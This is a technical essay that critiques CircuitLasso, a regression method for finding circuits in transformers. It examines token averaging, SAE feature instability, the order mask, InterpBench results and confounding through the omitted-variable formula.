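Setting the average to 2 doesn't determine the individual values, which could be 3 and 1 or 2 and 2. Even an average of zero is ambiguous, because positive and negative values can cancel. A norm is zero only when every value is zero, and the same is true of the average for a unit that is never negative, such as an SAE feature.

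Averages can be suitable variables. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that, under certain conditions, averages over groups of variables in a linear system form an exact causal model. This holds if every member of the earlier group has the same total effect on the later group. A linear unit that takes input only from its own position meets this requirement because it multiplies every token's value by the same weight. The attention head doesn't, because the first token contributes to both of its outputs, with a total weight of 1.5, and the second to only one, with a weight of 0.5. So averaging suits edges that stay at one position but distorts edges that carry information between positions, which is the main function of attention heads.

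When the variables are averages, even the direction of an effect can become unclear. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a toy model in which one component of X affects a component of Y, while another component of Y affects one of X, so the direction between the two averages depends on which components you change. The order of layers prevents this when a network processes a fixed text, but it can happen when a language model generates the text. Late units at one token then influence the next word, which determines the early units at the next token.

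How much damage averaging does depends on the network and the layer. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) replaced activations in a robot-control network with their SAE reconstructions. In the part called the expert, the robot's success rate was 93.8% without any replacement. It averaged 83.6% over 18 layers when each token kept its own SAE code, and 8.9% when one averaged code was copied to every token. In another part, which encodes the scene and the goal, averaging left success rates between 60% and 85% in the last four layers but caused complete failure in most earlier ones. This is a harsher test than a regression has to pass, because a regression doesn't feed the averages back into the network. But it shows that much of what a network uses can lie in the differences between tokens.

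*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a milder result. In five models, adding up signed edge scores over token positions cancelled only 7% to 13% of their total size. But this method computes a score at every position before adding, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of averaging the activations first.

Yin and colleagues first average each neuron's or SAE feature's activations over the sentence. If a feature is active on only one word, such as "himself", its average depends on sentence length, so the same activation counts twice as much in a sentence of five tokens as in one of ten. Averaging also lets features predict each other when they are active on different words. Their circuit includes a link between "hunger/thirst" and "-self", which they call spurious and attribute to biases in the training data, such as the two ideas often occurring in the same sentence. Occurring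 in the same sentence is enough to make one feature's average predict the other's.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues offer an alternative for gradient-based methods in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). They mark spans of text that play the same role in every example, so that scores can differ by position even when the examples differ in length. For a given size, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than circuits from earlier methods. A regression could also use spans, with one variable for each unit in each span. Ten spans would give ten times as many variables and up to a hundred times as many candidate edges.

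### Are SAE features better variables?

An SAE feature at a single token doesn't have the ambiguity of a norm. Setting it to a value moves the layer's activation by a definite amount along the feature's direction, so every later unit gets a definite input. The features don't capture the reconstruction error, which is a separate problem. SAE features are also easier to interpret than neurons.

But another SAE trained on the same activations might not find the same features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that many sparse descriptions can score similarly on the training objective, and that a readable feature need not be unique or identifiable, meaning that the evidence may not distinguish it from the alternatives.

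Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the size of the problem by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched features that pointed in similar directions. In the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features had a counterpart. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% did, and when nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of features still occurred in only one. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

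Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that about 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every SAE, though the axes for that region seem to differ from one SAE to another.

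A change of axes is enough to change the edge scores. Let two features measure the numbers in the pair from before, and let the later unit again subtract the second from the first. Its two incoming edges have scores 1 and −1. An SAE whose axes were rotated by 45 degrees would instead have the features

$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2},$$

if we ignore the rule that SAE features can't be negative. The later unit equals √2 times v, so the scores are now 0 and 1.41. One circuit has two edges of opposite sign and the other has a single edge, yet both describe the same computation correctly. Setting a feature is well defined within either SAE, so premise 1 can hold for both. What fails is the idea that there is one true list of edges between features for a regression to find.

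The number of unstable features depends on the kind of SAE. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, an older design that penalises the total size of the features had almost no unstable ones, but at comparable sparsity it captured less of the variation in the activations (about 83% to 86%, against 89%). They also built new SAEs from features that recurred across runs, and these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. An analyst who wants to interpret individual edges could use such features, or repeat the regression with several SAEs and see which edges recur. Checking that the features are readable is a poor substitute, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatically written explanations of the features could score highly even though few features recurred from one SAE to the next.

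## Fitting the equations by regression

Once every unit has a single number for each input, the recordings form a matrix X with one row per unit and one column per input. CircuitLasso's linear equations, one for each unit, can then be written together as

$$X = \mathbf{A}^{\top} X + e.$$

The entry $a_{ij}$ of the matrix **A** (in bold, to keep it apart from unit A of the small network) is the weight of unit i in the equation for unit j, and e holds the remainders. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that make the remainders as small as possible, and it almost always gives every permitted edge a nonzero weight. To get a sparse graph, CircuitLasso uses the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for the total size of the weights:

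$$\min_{\mathbf{A}} \; \|X - \mathbf{A}^{\top}X\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |a_{ij}|.$$

The first term is the sum of the squared remainders, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty uses absolute values instead of squares, many weights in the solution are exactly zero.

The objective needs a restriction on **A**, since otherwise each unit could predict itself. Statisticians usually require that the graph have no cycles. Searching all such graphs is hard because their number grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Also, the direction of an edge often can't be determined from the data. In the small network, for example, C = 2B and B = C/2 fit the recordings equally well.

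### The order mask

A known order removes both difficulties. CircuitLasso arranges the network's locations in order of computation, with attention before the block of neurons in each layer, and fixes a weight at zero unless the sender's location comes before the receiver's. For three locations, the matrix is

$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & A_{12} & A_{13} \\ 0 & 0 & A_{23} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

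where $A_{12}$ is a block of weights, one for every pair of a unit at location 1 and a unit at location 2. The zeros on and below the diagonal are the mask. In the small network, A and B share the first location, C has the second and Y the third, so the mask permits the five candidate edges and rules out any edge between A and B.

The mask also splits the problem into parts. Both terms of the objective are sums over receivers, and the weights into a receiver occur only in that receiver's part. The ban on cycles was all that connected the parts, because an edge from B to C rules out one from C to B. With a fixed order there is nothing left to coordinate, and one can minimise

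$$\Big\|x_j - \sum_{i \text{ before } j} a_{ij}x_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \text{ before } j} |a_{ij}|$$

separately for each unit j.

This idea predates its use on neural networks. Shojaie and Michailidis (2009) used it in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs* for variables with a natural order, such as measurements over time. With p variables, the search for a graph becomes p − 1 lasso regressions, and the total work grows no faster than that of computing all the covariances. Even so, if GPT-2 small contributes one attention output and one neuron-block output per layer, each 768 numbers wide, the mask leaves about 163 million weights to estimate.

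The equation for C shows what the lasso does with them. A and C have a correlation of 0.89, and regressing C on A alone gives a slope of 2. A least-squares regression on both A and B gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 2, which are the true local effects. Now add the penalty, with the squared error averaged over inputs. Raising B's weight b reduces the error at a rate of 2.5(2 − b), and the minimum is where this rate equals λ, so

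$$b = 2 - 0.4\lambda.$$

A's weight stays at zero, because giving A some weight would reduce the error at a rate of only 0.8λ. With λ = 0.5, the lasso finds the right edge, from B to C, but understates its strength with a score of 1.8. With λ = 5 the edge disappears, so whether it appears depends on a setting that the analyst chooses.

Shojaie and Michailidis proved that the lasso recovers the true graph only under stringent conditions, and that milder conditions suffice for the adaptive lasso, which penalises an edge more heavily if its weight was small in a first fit.

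### CircuitLasso step by step

To find edges between a transformer's attention heads and neuron blocks, Yin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pool the prompts. Each task comes with a set of clean prompts and an equally large set of corrupted ones. CircuitLasso puts both into one dataset and ignores which clean prompt belongs to which corrupted one.
2. Run the model, record the activations at every location, and average them over tokens.
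3. Standardise each predictor, so that its squared values sum to 1 over the prompts.
4. Solve the regressions with an algorithm called FISTA. It repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the squared error, then moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if the weight would change sign. It ends when a round improves the objective by less than one part in a million.
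5. Convert the weights back to the original scale, and read the circuit off them.

Step 3 is necessary because the penalty depends on the scale of measurement. If an analyst recorded ten times B instead of B, its weight in the equation for C would be 0.2 instead of 2, and the penalty on it would be a tenth as large. Standardising the predictors prevents this, but it doesn't change the scale of the receivers. If C were 0.02B, a λ of 0.05 would be enough to remove the edge. So if every equation uses the same λ, receivers with small activations lose their edges first.

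Step 5 restores the senders' original scale, so each weight becomes an effect per unit of raw activation. A sender with small activations can therefore have a large weight while contributing little. Sorting the edges by final weight ranks them on a different scale from the one the lasso used to select them.

Extracting the circuit also requires a rule for turning a group of weights into one edge and a cutoff for how large the weights must be for that edge to count. The rule is necessary because the weights connect single coordinates, whereas the edges of the benchmark circuits connect whole heads and blocks. Yin and colleagues specify neither the rule nor the cutoff, though both affect how many edges the method reports.

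### Layer by layer with SAE features

For SAE features, Yin and colleagues fit one pair of locations at a time. They took GPT-2 small's activations after each of its 12 layers, converted them into 32,768 features per layer, and averaged each feature over each of 8,551 sentences. The sentences came from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, in which linguists marked sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Each equation has about four times as many candidate parents as observations, so least squares alone would usually have infinitely many perfect solutions, and the penalty mostly determines which coefficients the regression returns.

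Fitting one pair of layers at a time can produce weights that combine direct and indirect effects. In the small network, for example, predicting Y from the first layer alone leaves out C, so B's weight is its total effect of 5. The version for heads and blocks includes all earlier locations in each equation, so it can in principle separate a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate location. The problem matters less for neighbouring layers, because no other modelled layer lies between them.

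Another equation predicts the linguists' verdict from the features of the last layer. Since its target is the human label and not a GPT-2 output, the equation describes how well the features predict grammaticality, whether or not GPT-2 uses them for that. They add little, since the equation is right on 72.8% of test sentences with the penalty that Yin and colleagues selected and on 69.1% with the strongest penalty they tried, which shrinks nearly all the weights away. About 14% of the features, or some 4,600, have weights above 0.41 in absolute value in the selected equation, so it isn't especially sparse either.

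To draw a circuit, they start from features with large weights in this equation and trace each one back to its most influential parents, layer by layer. The largest weight, 12.3, belongs to the feature for words ending in "-self". In "He said that himself was hungry", this feature has an activation of 1.35 at one token and 0 at the others. The average is 0.17, so the feature contributes about 2.1 to the prediction. A feature that was active at every token could contribute as much with a far smaller weight. They checked what features respond to by changing words, and replacing "himself" with "him" reduces the activation to 0. This supports the feature's label but not the edges into it. They chose which features to display partly for readability, so the published tree is not a representative sample of the fitted edges. It includes the path from hunger to "-self", which they consider spurious.

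Yin and colleagues tested whole feature circuits by removing features inside GPT-2. Their circuits performed about as well as those of SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervention. They removed edges, however, by setting weights to zero in the fitted equations. This shows that a few edges drive the equations' predictions, but it provides little evidence about GPT-2.

### A benchmark with known circuits

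Testing whether a method recovers true edges requires a network whose circuit is known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made 86 such small transformers in *InterpBench*, training each to carry out a simple program whose steps form a known circuit. During training they replaced the activation of a head or block with its value on another input, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from what the program gives after the corresponding replacement. They also replaced the activations of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components continued to affect the output.

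Even so, the circuits may be imperfect. Gupta and colleagues found that setting components outside them to zero changes the output. They mention this as a possible sign of imperfection, but they also regard zeroing as an unreliable test.

Yin and colleagues used the 16 main transformers and a seventeenth, which Gupta and colleagues had trained to follow a simplified version of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and with EAP-ig, which averages the gradients over several points. They measured error by the structural Hamming distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. With the order fixed, this is the total number of missing and extra edges.

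The first two columns of numbers in the table come from Yin and colleagues. The other three cover only the 16 main transformers and are calculated from Yin and colleagues' results for each circuit. The empty graph, which has no edges, is included for comparison.

| Method | Mean errors, 17 tasks | Mean runtime | Mean errors, 16 circuits | True edges missed | Extra edges per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
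| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 2.35 | 57% | 0.44 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 2.19 | 50% | 0.54 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 3.08 | 67% | 0.85 |
| Empty graph | – | – | 3.31 | 100% | 0 |

Yin and colleagues summarise their result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy", which they intend as a descriptive comparison, not a claim of statistical equivalence. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso had a slightly lower mean error (2.84) but took 3.7 times as long, which removes the speed advantage over EAP-ig.

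The two methods are on par, but each misses about half of the true edges or more. The 16 circuits have 53 edges in total, so a method that always predicted no edges would average 3.31 errors per circuit. CircuitLasso made only 29% fewer errors than that. On five of the 16 circuits it did no better than predicting no edges, and on four of those five it found no true edges.

The exact ties between CircuitLasso and EAP-ig on 11 of the 16 circuits are also less impressive than they look. Nine of the circuits have only two edges. EAP-ig found one of the two edges in all nine and added no incorrect ones, and CircuitLasso did the same in seven, which account for most of the ties. Any method that returns only one of the two edges gets the same score, whichever edge it returns.

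The seventeenth task, the only one drawn from a real language model, strongly influences the overall means. Those means imply roughly 16 errors on that task for CircuitLasso, 15.7 for EAP-ig and 12 for EAP. So plain EAP seems to have done best on it, despite being the worst of the three on the small circuits.

An empty graph is a harsh comparison, though, because it scores well just for being sparse. In *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, Petersen (2025) proposes comparing any method for finding causal graphs with guessing. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) does this with random graphs that have as many edges as the estimated graph, so sparsity gives neither an advantage.

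CircuitLasso would probably do well in such a comparison. In a transformer with two layers, each with four heads and one neuron block, the order mask permits 33 edges, so a randomly chosen edge has a 6% chance of being in a two-edge circuit. On the nine circuits with two edges, CircuitLasso reported a single edge in seven, always a true one, and none in the other two. Over all 16 circuits, about 76% of the edges it reported were true, and the false ones were all in two circuits. The large weights carry information about the circuit but don't recover most of it.

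It is uncertain whether this precision would carry over to an ordinary language model. Gupta and colleagues explain that their extra penalty makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A regression can't give an edge to a component that never varies, so false edges are easier to avoid in these models than in a network where nearly everything varies. Gupta and colleagues also warn that their models are very small and perform only one task each.

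### A ranking of dependencies

Yin and colleagues use the weights only to rank connections, so they describe their goal as finding the "dependency skeleton", meaning which components influence which others. They defend this by arguing that a real dependency generally produces a nonzero coefficient even when the true equation isn't linear, and that the penalty removes weak dependencies whatever their source, which makes the result conservative.

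The first ground gives a reason to expect nonzero weights on real edges, but a correct skeleton also needs zeros where there is no edge. The second doesn't justify expecting those zeros, because a penalty that ignores the source of a dependency will keep a strong dependency that comes from a missing common cause. The paper's wording is also less cautious in places. Its description of the procedure states that the weight matrix "encodes the causal relations between neuron locations".

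Structural Hamming distance is an odd way to test a claim about ranking, because it compares graphs after a cutoff has discarded the ranking. Gupta and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which requires no cutoff. It is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. By this measure, EAP-ig was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, a slower method that tests edges by intervention. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because the gradients in these models were very small, so beating it on this benchmark is not much of an achievement. Reporting the same measure for CircuitLasso would show directly how well it ranks edges, and its unstated cutoff would no longer matter.

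### Could variances give the answer away?

A well-known objection to learning graphs by least squares concerns the order of the variables. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, noticed that in typical simulations, variance grows along the causal order, because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise of its own. A least-squares score rewards this pattern. Suppose one variable causes another, and we don't know which is which. The total squared error of the model in which X causes Y is

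$$\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y \mid X),$$

where the second term is the variance of Y that X leaves unexplained. This is smaller than the error of the reverse model exactly when X has the smaller variance. So the score favours arrows from low variance to high, whatever the true direction.

Reisach and colleagues tested how much this matters with a deliberately simple baseline, which sorts the variables by variance and then uses lasso to regress each one on those before it. On raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-regarded algorithms that learn the graph and the weights together. After the data were standardised, which gives all variables the same variance, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse. In the simulations, variance increased along more than 94% of causal paths on average. In a real protein signalling dataset, it increased along 57%, which is close to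 chance.

The small network has the same pattern. The variances of A, B, C and Y are 1, 1.25, 5 and 31.25, so sorting by variance gives the correct order. If someone recorded C divided by 10 instead, its variance would be 0.05, and the baseline would put it first.

Yin and colleagues correctly reply that the objection doesn't apply to CircuitLasso, because the architecture determines the order and the mask prevents the regression from changing it.

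The remaining step is to choose each variable's parents. CircuitLasso in effect uses the second half of the crude baseline, a lasso regression of each variable on its predecessors, but with the true order instead of a guessed one. Reisach and colleagues note that this step can recover the graph from enough data if the order is right. But that result assumes each variable has its own independent noise, which units in a network lack.

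Variance could also help on InterpBench for a reason unrelated to order. If components outside the circuit barely vary on the task's inputs, simply linking the highest-variance components might find many true edges without estimating any influence. Testing this as another baseline would take very little work.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Yin and colleagues also applied the lasso to Bias-in-Bios, a collection of short biographies where the task is to predict a person's profession. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The test set is balanced, so a classifier that has learned gender instead of profession does badly on it.

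They fitted a lasso classifier to the SAE features of one layer, inspected the features with large weights, and zeroed those that seemed related to gender. For Gemma-2-9B, a classifier trained directly on the biased set reached 70.8% on the balanced set. Removing the features raised this to 81.5%, and then retraining the classifier raised it to 96.9%. SHIFT reached 77.1% without retraining and 96.0% with it, and a simple probe on the same SAE features reached 95.0%.

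This is a good result for SAE features combined with human inspection, and it required far fewer resources than SHIFT. It provides no evidence about edges between units, because all the model's weights run from the features of a single layer to the profession label. Yin and colleagues call the procedure "equivalent to training a sparse linear classifier".

### How observational are the data?

Yin and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it uses only observational data. This fairly describes the experiment on 8,551 sentences, which linguists wrote for other purposes. It fits the InterpBench experiment less well, because half of the prompts there are corrupted versions made to contrast with the other half, and choosing inputs for their contrast is a kind of experiment.

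Corrupting the input does not intervene on the units directly. Every unit still takes the value that the network computes for it, whereas Narendra and colleagues set some filters to zero to separate them from the rest. The pooled data can reliably show how the corruption affects each unit, but they are only observational evidence of how one unit affects another.

Contrasting prompts help a regression by ensuring that the units relevant to the task vary. They can also make the units' influences harder to tell apart, because when two prompts differ in one respect, all the units that respond to that difference change together. In the small network, a contrast that quadrupled the variance of U1 would raise the correlation between A and B from 0.89 to 0.97.

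*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) states that two different response functions can agree on all the observed data and still have different slopes in a direction the data don't cover, so recordings alone can't determine the effect of an intervention in that direction. Changing one unit while holding its neighbours fixed is often an intervention of this kind, because there may be no prompt, clean or corrupted, that produces this change.

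## Confounding: shared inputs and missing causes

Confounding is the usual reason to distrust a regression on non-experimental data. People who take vitamins may be healthier because they are richer, and a survey without income data can't be used to separate the two explanations. If confounders are unobserved common causes, a neural network seems to have none. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that "we know all the material and formal causes of the network", and anyone who has the weights can record every activation.

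Recording every unit in a network doesn't prevent confounding, because a regression adjusts only for the variables in its equation. All units also share the input as a common cause. In ordinary runs only the input varies, so every correlation between two units comes from variation in the input, whether or not one unit feeds into the other.

### A strong predictor with no effect

In the small network, where A = U1, B = U1 + 0.5 U2 and C = 2B, regressing C on A alone gives a slope of 2 and explains 80% of the variance of C. Yet setting A to any value leaves C unchanged. A and C are associated because U1 drives both A and B. When B is added to the regression, A's weight falls to 0.

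Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found units like A in a real network. They studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with nouns. In prompts such as "the men in the park", removing certain SAE features from the plural noun made the model produce singular verbs instead of plural ones. Other features also marked the noun as plural, but altering them had no effect on the verb. These features would still help predict the verb in ordinary runs, because the noun determines both the features and the verb.

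### The omitted-variable formula

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let x be the sender, z another cause and y the receiver, all measured from their means, with

$$y = \beta x + \gamma z.$$

Now regress z on x. This splits z into a part that x predicts and a remainder r that is uncorrelated with x:

$$z = \delta x + r, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(x,z)}{\text{Var}(x)}.$$

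Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y = (\beta + \gamma\delta)\,x + \gamma r.$$

A regression of y on x alone therefore has the slope β + γδ, where β is the direct effect and γδ is the error from omitting z. The error is zero only if z has no effect on y or is uncorrelated with x. For A and C, with B omitted, β is 0, γ is 2 and δ is 1, so the slope is 2.

In *Linear Models*, Pearl recommends small linear systems as a "microscope" for problems like this, and several properties of the formula also matter in large networks. Sample size doesn't appear in it, so more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If several causes are missing, their biases add up. For example, a thousand omitted units that each contribute 0.002 in the same direction shift the estimated weight by 2. When the regression includes other predictors, δ becomes the weight of x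 in a regression of z on x and those predictors.

The formula is the same whether the omitted variable is a confounder or lies between x and y, so an analyst needs the wiring diagram to tell the two cases apart. With C omitted, B's weight in the equation for Y is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, which is B's total effect. The slope of 2 for A, by contrast, does not measure any effect of A.

### When the regression contains every cause it needs

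Including every direct input of the receiving unit is sufficient to avoid this error. The receiver's value is a deterministic function of its direct inputs, so once they are in the equation, no other earlier unit adds information about it. If the function is linear and no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others, least squares gives the direct inputs their true weights and all other predictors a weight of zero.

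This condition is weaker than causal sufficiency, the assumption that the model includes every common cause of its variables. A model of A, B and C violates causal sufficiency because it omits U1. The equation for C is still correct because it includes B, the only direct input of C.

A good fit does not show that the condition holds. Suppose the first layer had another unit, D = U2, with no connection to C, and the analyst recorded A and D but not B. The regression would find

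$$C = 2A + D,$$

which fits perfectly, although neither A nor D affects C.

Adding predictors can also worsen confounding if the set is still incomplete. Suppose a second-layer unit E copies D, and D is missing from the data. Regressing E on A alone gives a weight of 0, which is correct. Regressing it on A and B gives E = 2B − 2A, which is another perfect fit, but both edges are false.

### What is missing in a transformer

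Joshi and colleagues write each layer of a network as a function of the previous layer's full activations. In a transformer, the residual stream after one layer contains all the causes of any unit in the next layer, provided it is taken whole and at every position the unit can read, because earlier layers can influence the unit only through the stream. But regressions rarely use the whole stream, and the smaller descriptions they use can leave out causes.

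If the variables are the outputs of heads and neuron blocks, it is not enough to include only the previous layer's outputs, because the stream also contains what all the earlier layers added and the token's embedding, the vector with which the stream begins. CircuitLasso's version for heads and blocks includes all earlier locations, which covers the earlier layers. But the locations Yin and colleagues name are attention and neuron-block outputs, so the embedding seems to be missing. That could matter a lot, since the embedding identifies the word that everything else at that position responds to.

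Attention adds causes from other positions. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's example, "We were sitting on the river bank", attention at "bank" takes in information from "river", which helps the model choose the right sense of "bank". A regression that used only the units at "bank" would omit this information. CircuitLasso's averages over tokens include both words, but an average is a distorted record of the value that the receiver read, and adjusting for a distorted cause removes only part of the confounding. If the recorded version of B contained an unrelated fluctuation with a variance of 0.25, regressing C on A and this version of B would give each a weight of 1, with half of B's weight having moved to A.

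The next layer receives the full residual stream, including the reconstruction error that SAE features leave out, so a layer's features are a complete set of causes only if the error is zero or enters the regression as additional variables. The resulting bias depends on whether the error is correlated with the features. Training tends to prevent this correlation, because if the error rose and fell with a feature, adjusting that feature's direction in the reconstruction would reduce the error. But this applies only to single tokens of the SAE's own training text, and only if the SAE's design lets the directions adjust freely. The correlation may appear in other text. It may also appear when an analyst averages over a sentence, because the error at one word can be correlated with features at another.

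Correlated features can also merge. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE with too few features for its data blends features that occur together, because representing several imperfectly reduces the reconstruction error more than representing one perfectly. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that its training algorithm recovers all the features only if they don't co-occur too often.

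If an SAE had a single feature for both A and B in the small network, the best feature (ignoring sparsity) would raise A by 0.66 and B by 0.75. Raising this feature by 1 increases C by 1.5, and a regression of C on the feature gives the same number. The edge score is right, but the feature has a correlation of 0.97 with A, so an analyst who labelled it by what activates it could easily call it "A" and conclude that A drives C. No adjustment of the regression can remove this confounding, because the feature itself combines A and B.

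### Graphs built from a few active features

Analysts also omit features to save compute. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes a causal graph for an image generator. Each variable in the graph records whether an SAE feature was among the most active on an image. The graph comes from the PC algorithm, which infers edges from statistical independences and assumes causal sufficiency. A feature that never ranks among the most active can still influence others, which would violate that assumption.

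*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) is a more extreme case. The paper trains an SAE with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and fits a sparse linear SEM, with a penalty that rules out cycles, to the 64 features that are active most often. All the features come from the same layer, so the network computes none of them from another, and the correct number of edges is zero. Yet the method found between 226 and 260 edges on each of three sets of reasoning questions. The associations must come from causes the features share, such as the prompt and earlier layers, or from the way the SAE encodes the layer.

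Meherab and colleagues tested their graphs by setting features to zero and measuring the change in downstream features. The most connected features scored 5.65 on average, where 1 is chance. But they intervened on the fitted equations, not on GPT-2, so the test could not have revealed false edges. A high score was also nearly guaranteed, because many of the randomly chosen features used for comparison had no outgoing edges. They do list the use of a single layer as a limitation, though on the grounds that reasoning probably spans several layers.

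### From hunger to "-self"

Yin and colleagues report an edge from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 of GPT-2 small to the "-self" feature in layer 12. They call the edge spurious and attribute it to biases in the training data. Word order supports them in at least one case. In "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature is active only at "himself", which comes before "hungry". GPT-2 can't pass information from a later word to an earlier one, so nothing it computed at "hungry" could have activated the "-self" feature. The sentence is the common cause of both features' activity, and averaging over tokens hides the word order.

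"Training data" is ambiguous here. If the two ideas co-occur in the 8,551 sentences used for the regression, the edge may be an artefact of those sentences, with no corresponding link in GPT-2. If they co-occur in GPT-2's training text, GPT-2 may have learned a real but unwanted link. Yin and colleagues suggest using such paths to find biases and correct them by editing the model, but that would help only if the link is real. One could test this by zeroing the hunger feature in GPT-2 on sentences where "hungry" comes first and checking whether "-self" responds.

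Yin and colleagues seem to have judged this edge by its meaning, and they judged others the same way. They describe an edge from "hunger/thirst" in layer 9 to "ate/eat" in layer 10 as cause and effect, because hunger leads people to eat. But words for hunger and eating also tend to occur together, so this edge has the same alternative explanation as the one they reject. An edge that matches how people behave may still not describe a causal link inside GPT-2.

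### Does the penalty make the map conservative?

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that causal sufficiency holds only approximately because of the residual stream and the SAE reconstruction error. They still call the result a "conservative map" of the strongest dependencies, because the remainder absorbs the contributions of anything the model omits and the penalty removes weak dependencies.

By the omitted-variable formula, the remainder absorbs only γr, the part of the missing cause's contribution that is uncorrelated with the predictors. The correlated part, γδx, becomes part of the fitted x term and changes the coefficient of x by γδ. This contradicts the claim that the remainder absorbs the whole contribution.

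As for the penalty, it can treat a confounded edge almost exactly like a true one. With B missing from the data, the lasso gives the false edge from A to C a weight of

$$a = 2 - 0.5\lambda.$$

With B present, the true edge from B to C gets 2 − 0.4λ. At λ = 0.5 the false edge scores 1.75 and the true one 1.8, so nobody could tell from the scores which edge is true. Removing the false edge requires raising λ to 4, which would have shrunk the true edge to 0.4.

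More data doesn't solve this problem either. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) examines simulated linear networks in which two variables have a hidden common cause. In some of them, a method that assigns probabilities to edges gave a false edge about as high a probability as the true ones. The paper calls this "silent failure". As the number of observations grew, weaker confounding was enough to make the method favor the false edge.

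The lasso can introduce confounding even when every cause is in the data. *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* (Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) shows that the lasso can systematically drop variables the regression needs for adjustment, even in large samples with few true effects.

For example, suppose a unit R adds up ten earlier units, each with a weight of 0.2. Each of the ten equals U1 plus its own independent input with variance 1. The analyst records all ten and also A, which equals U1 and has no effect on R. Least squares correctly gives each of the ten a weight of 0.2 and A a weight of 0. But if the analyst standardises the predictors, as CircuitLasso does, and sets λ to 1, the lasso drops all ten true causes and reports a single edge, from A, with a weight of 1.5, because A captures what the ten have in common at a lower total penalty. This value of λ isn't extreme, since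 the same procedure would leave the true edge from B to C in the small network with a weight of about 1.55. A penalty that prefers a few strong edges to many weak ones may be a poor choice for a network that spreads its computation over many units.

The best evidence that CircuitLasso is conservative is that it reported few false edges on the InterpBench circuits, but these are an easy test because components outside the circuit barely vary. In the two circuits with false edges, seven of the nine edges it reported were false. EAP-ig, which doesn't rely on correlations between units, reported just as many false edges there, so something other than confounding may have caused them.

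### What an intervention removes, and what it leaves

*Mechanistic?* (2024) points out that researchers can study networks rigorously, unlike human brains, because they can intervene on the networks. Setting A by hand replaces the equation A = U1 with a constant, so U1 no longer affects A. Any change in C must then come from A. Since C doesn't change, A has no effect on it.

Joshi and colleagues give a realistic example of confounding. Activations at some layer may accurately predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, but a different concept in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations breaks their link with the earlier concept, so it tests whether the activations themselves affect refusal.

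Intervening on a unit removes confounding only for that unit. It doesn't test whether other units' coefficients are correct, so confirming some edges by intervention doesn't validate a whole graph. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares two graphs of SAE features in networks trained on cell data, one built from interventions and the other from features being active together. The graphs have no sending features in common, so no edge was tested both ways. They share 91% to 95% of their receiving features, which the paper takes as validation of both methods, but features that respond to many things could appear as receivers in both graphs even if every edge in the co-activation graph were false.

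Activation patching compares two runs on the same prompt, which rules out confounding by the prompt, but the replacement activations come from another prompt and carry everything that differed between the two prompts. Suppose an analyst treats the whole first layer of the small network as one unit. The input U1 = 1, U2 = 2 gives A = 1, B = 2 and C = 4, and the input U1 = 3, U2 = 4 gives A = 3, B = 5 and C = 10. Patching the first layer from the second input into the first raises C by 6. This is the correct effect of the replacement, but it doesn't show that the effect runs through B and not A, or that the change in U1 accounts for 4 of the 6 and the change in U2 for the other 2.

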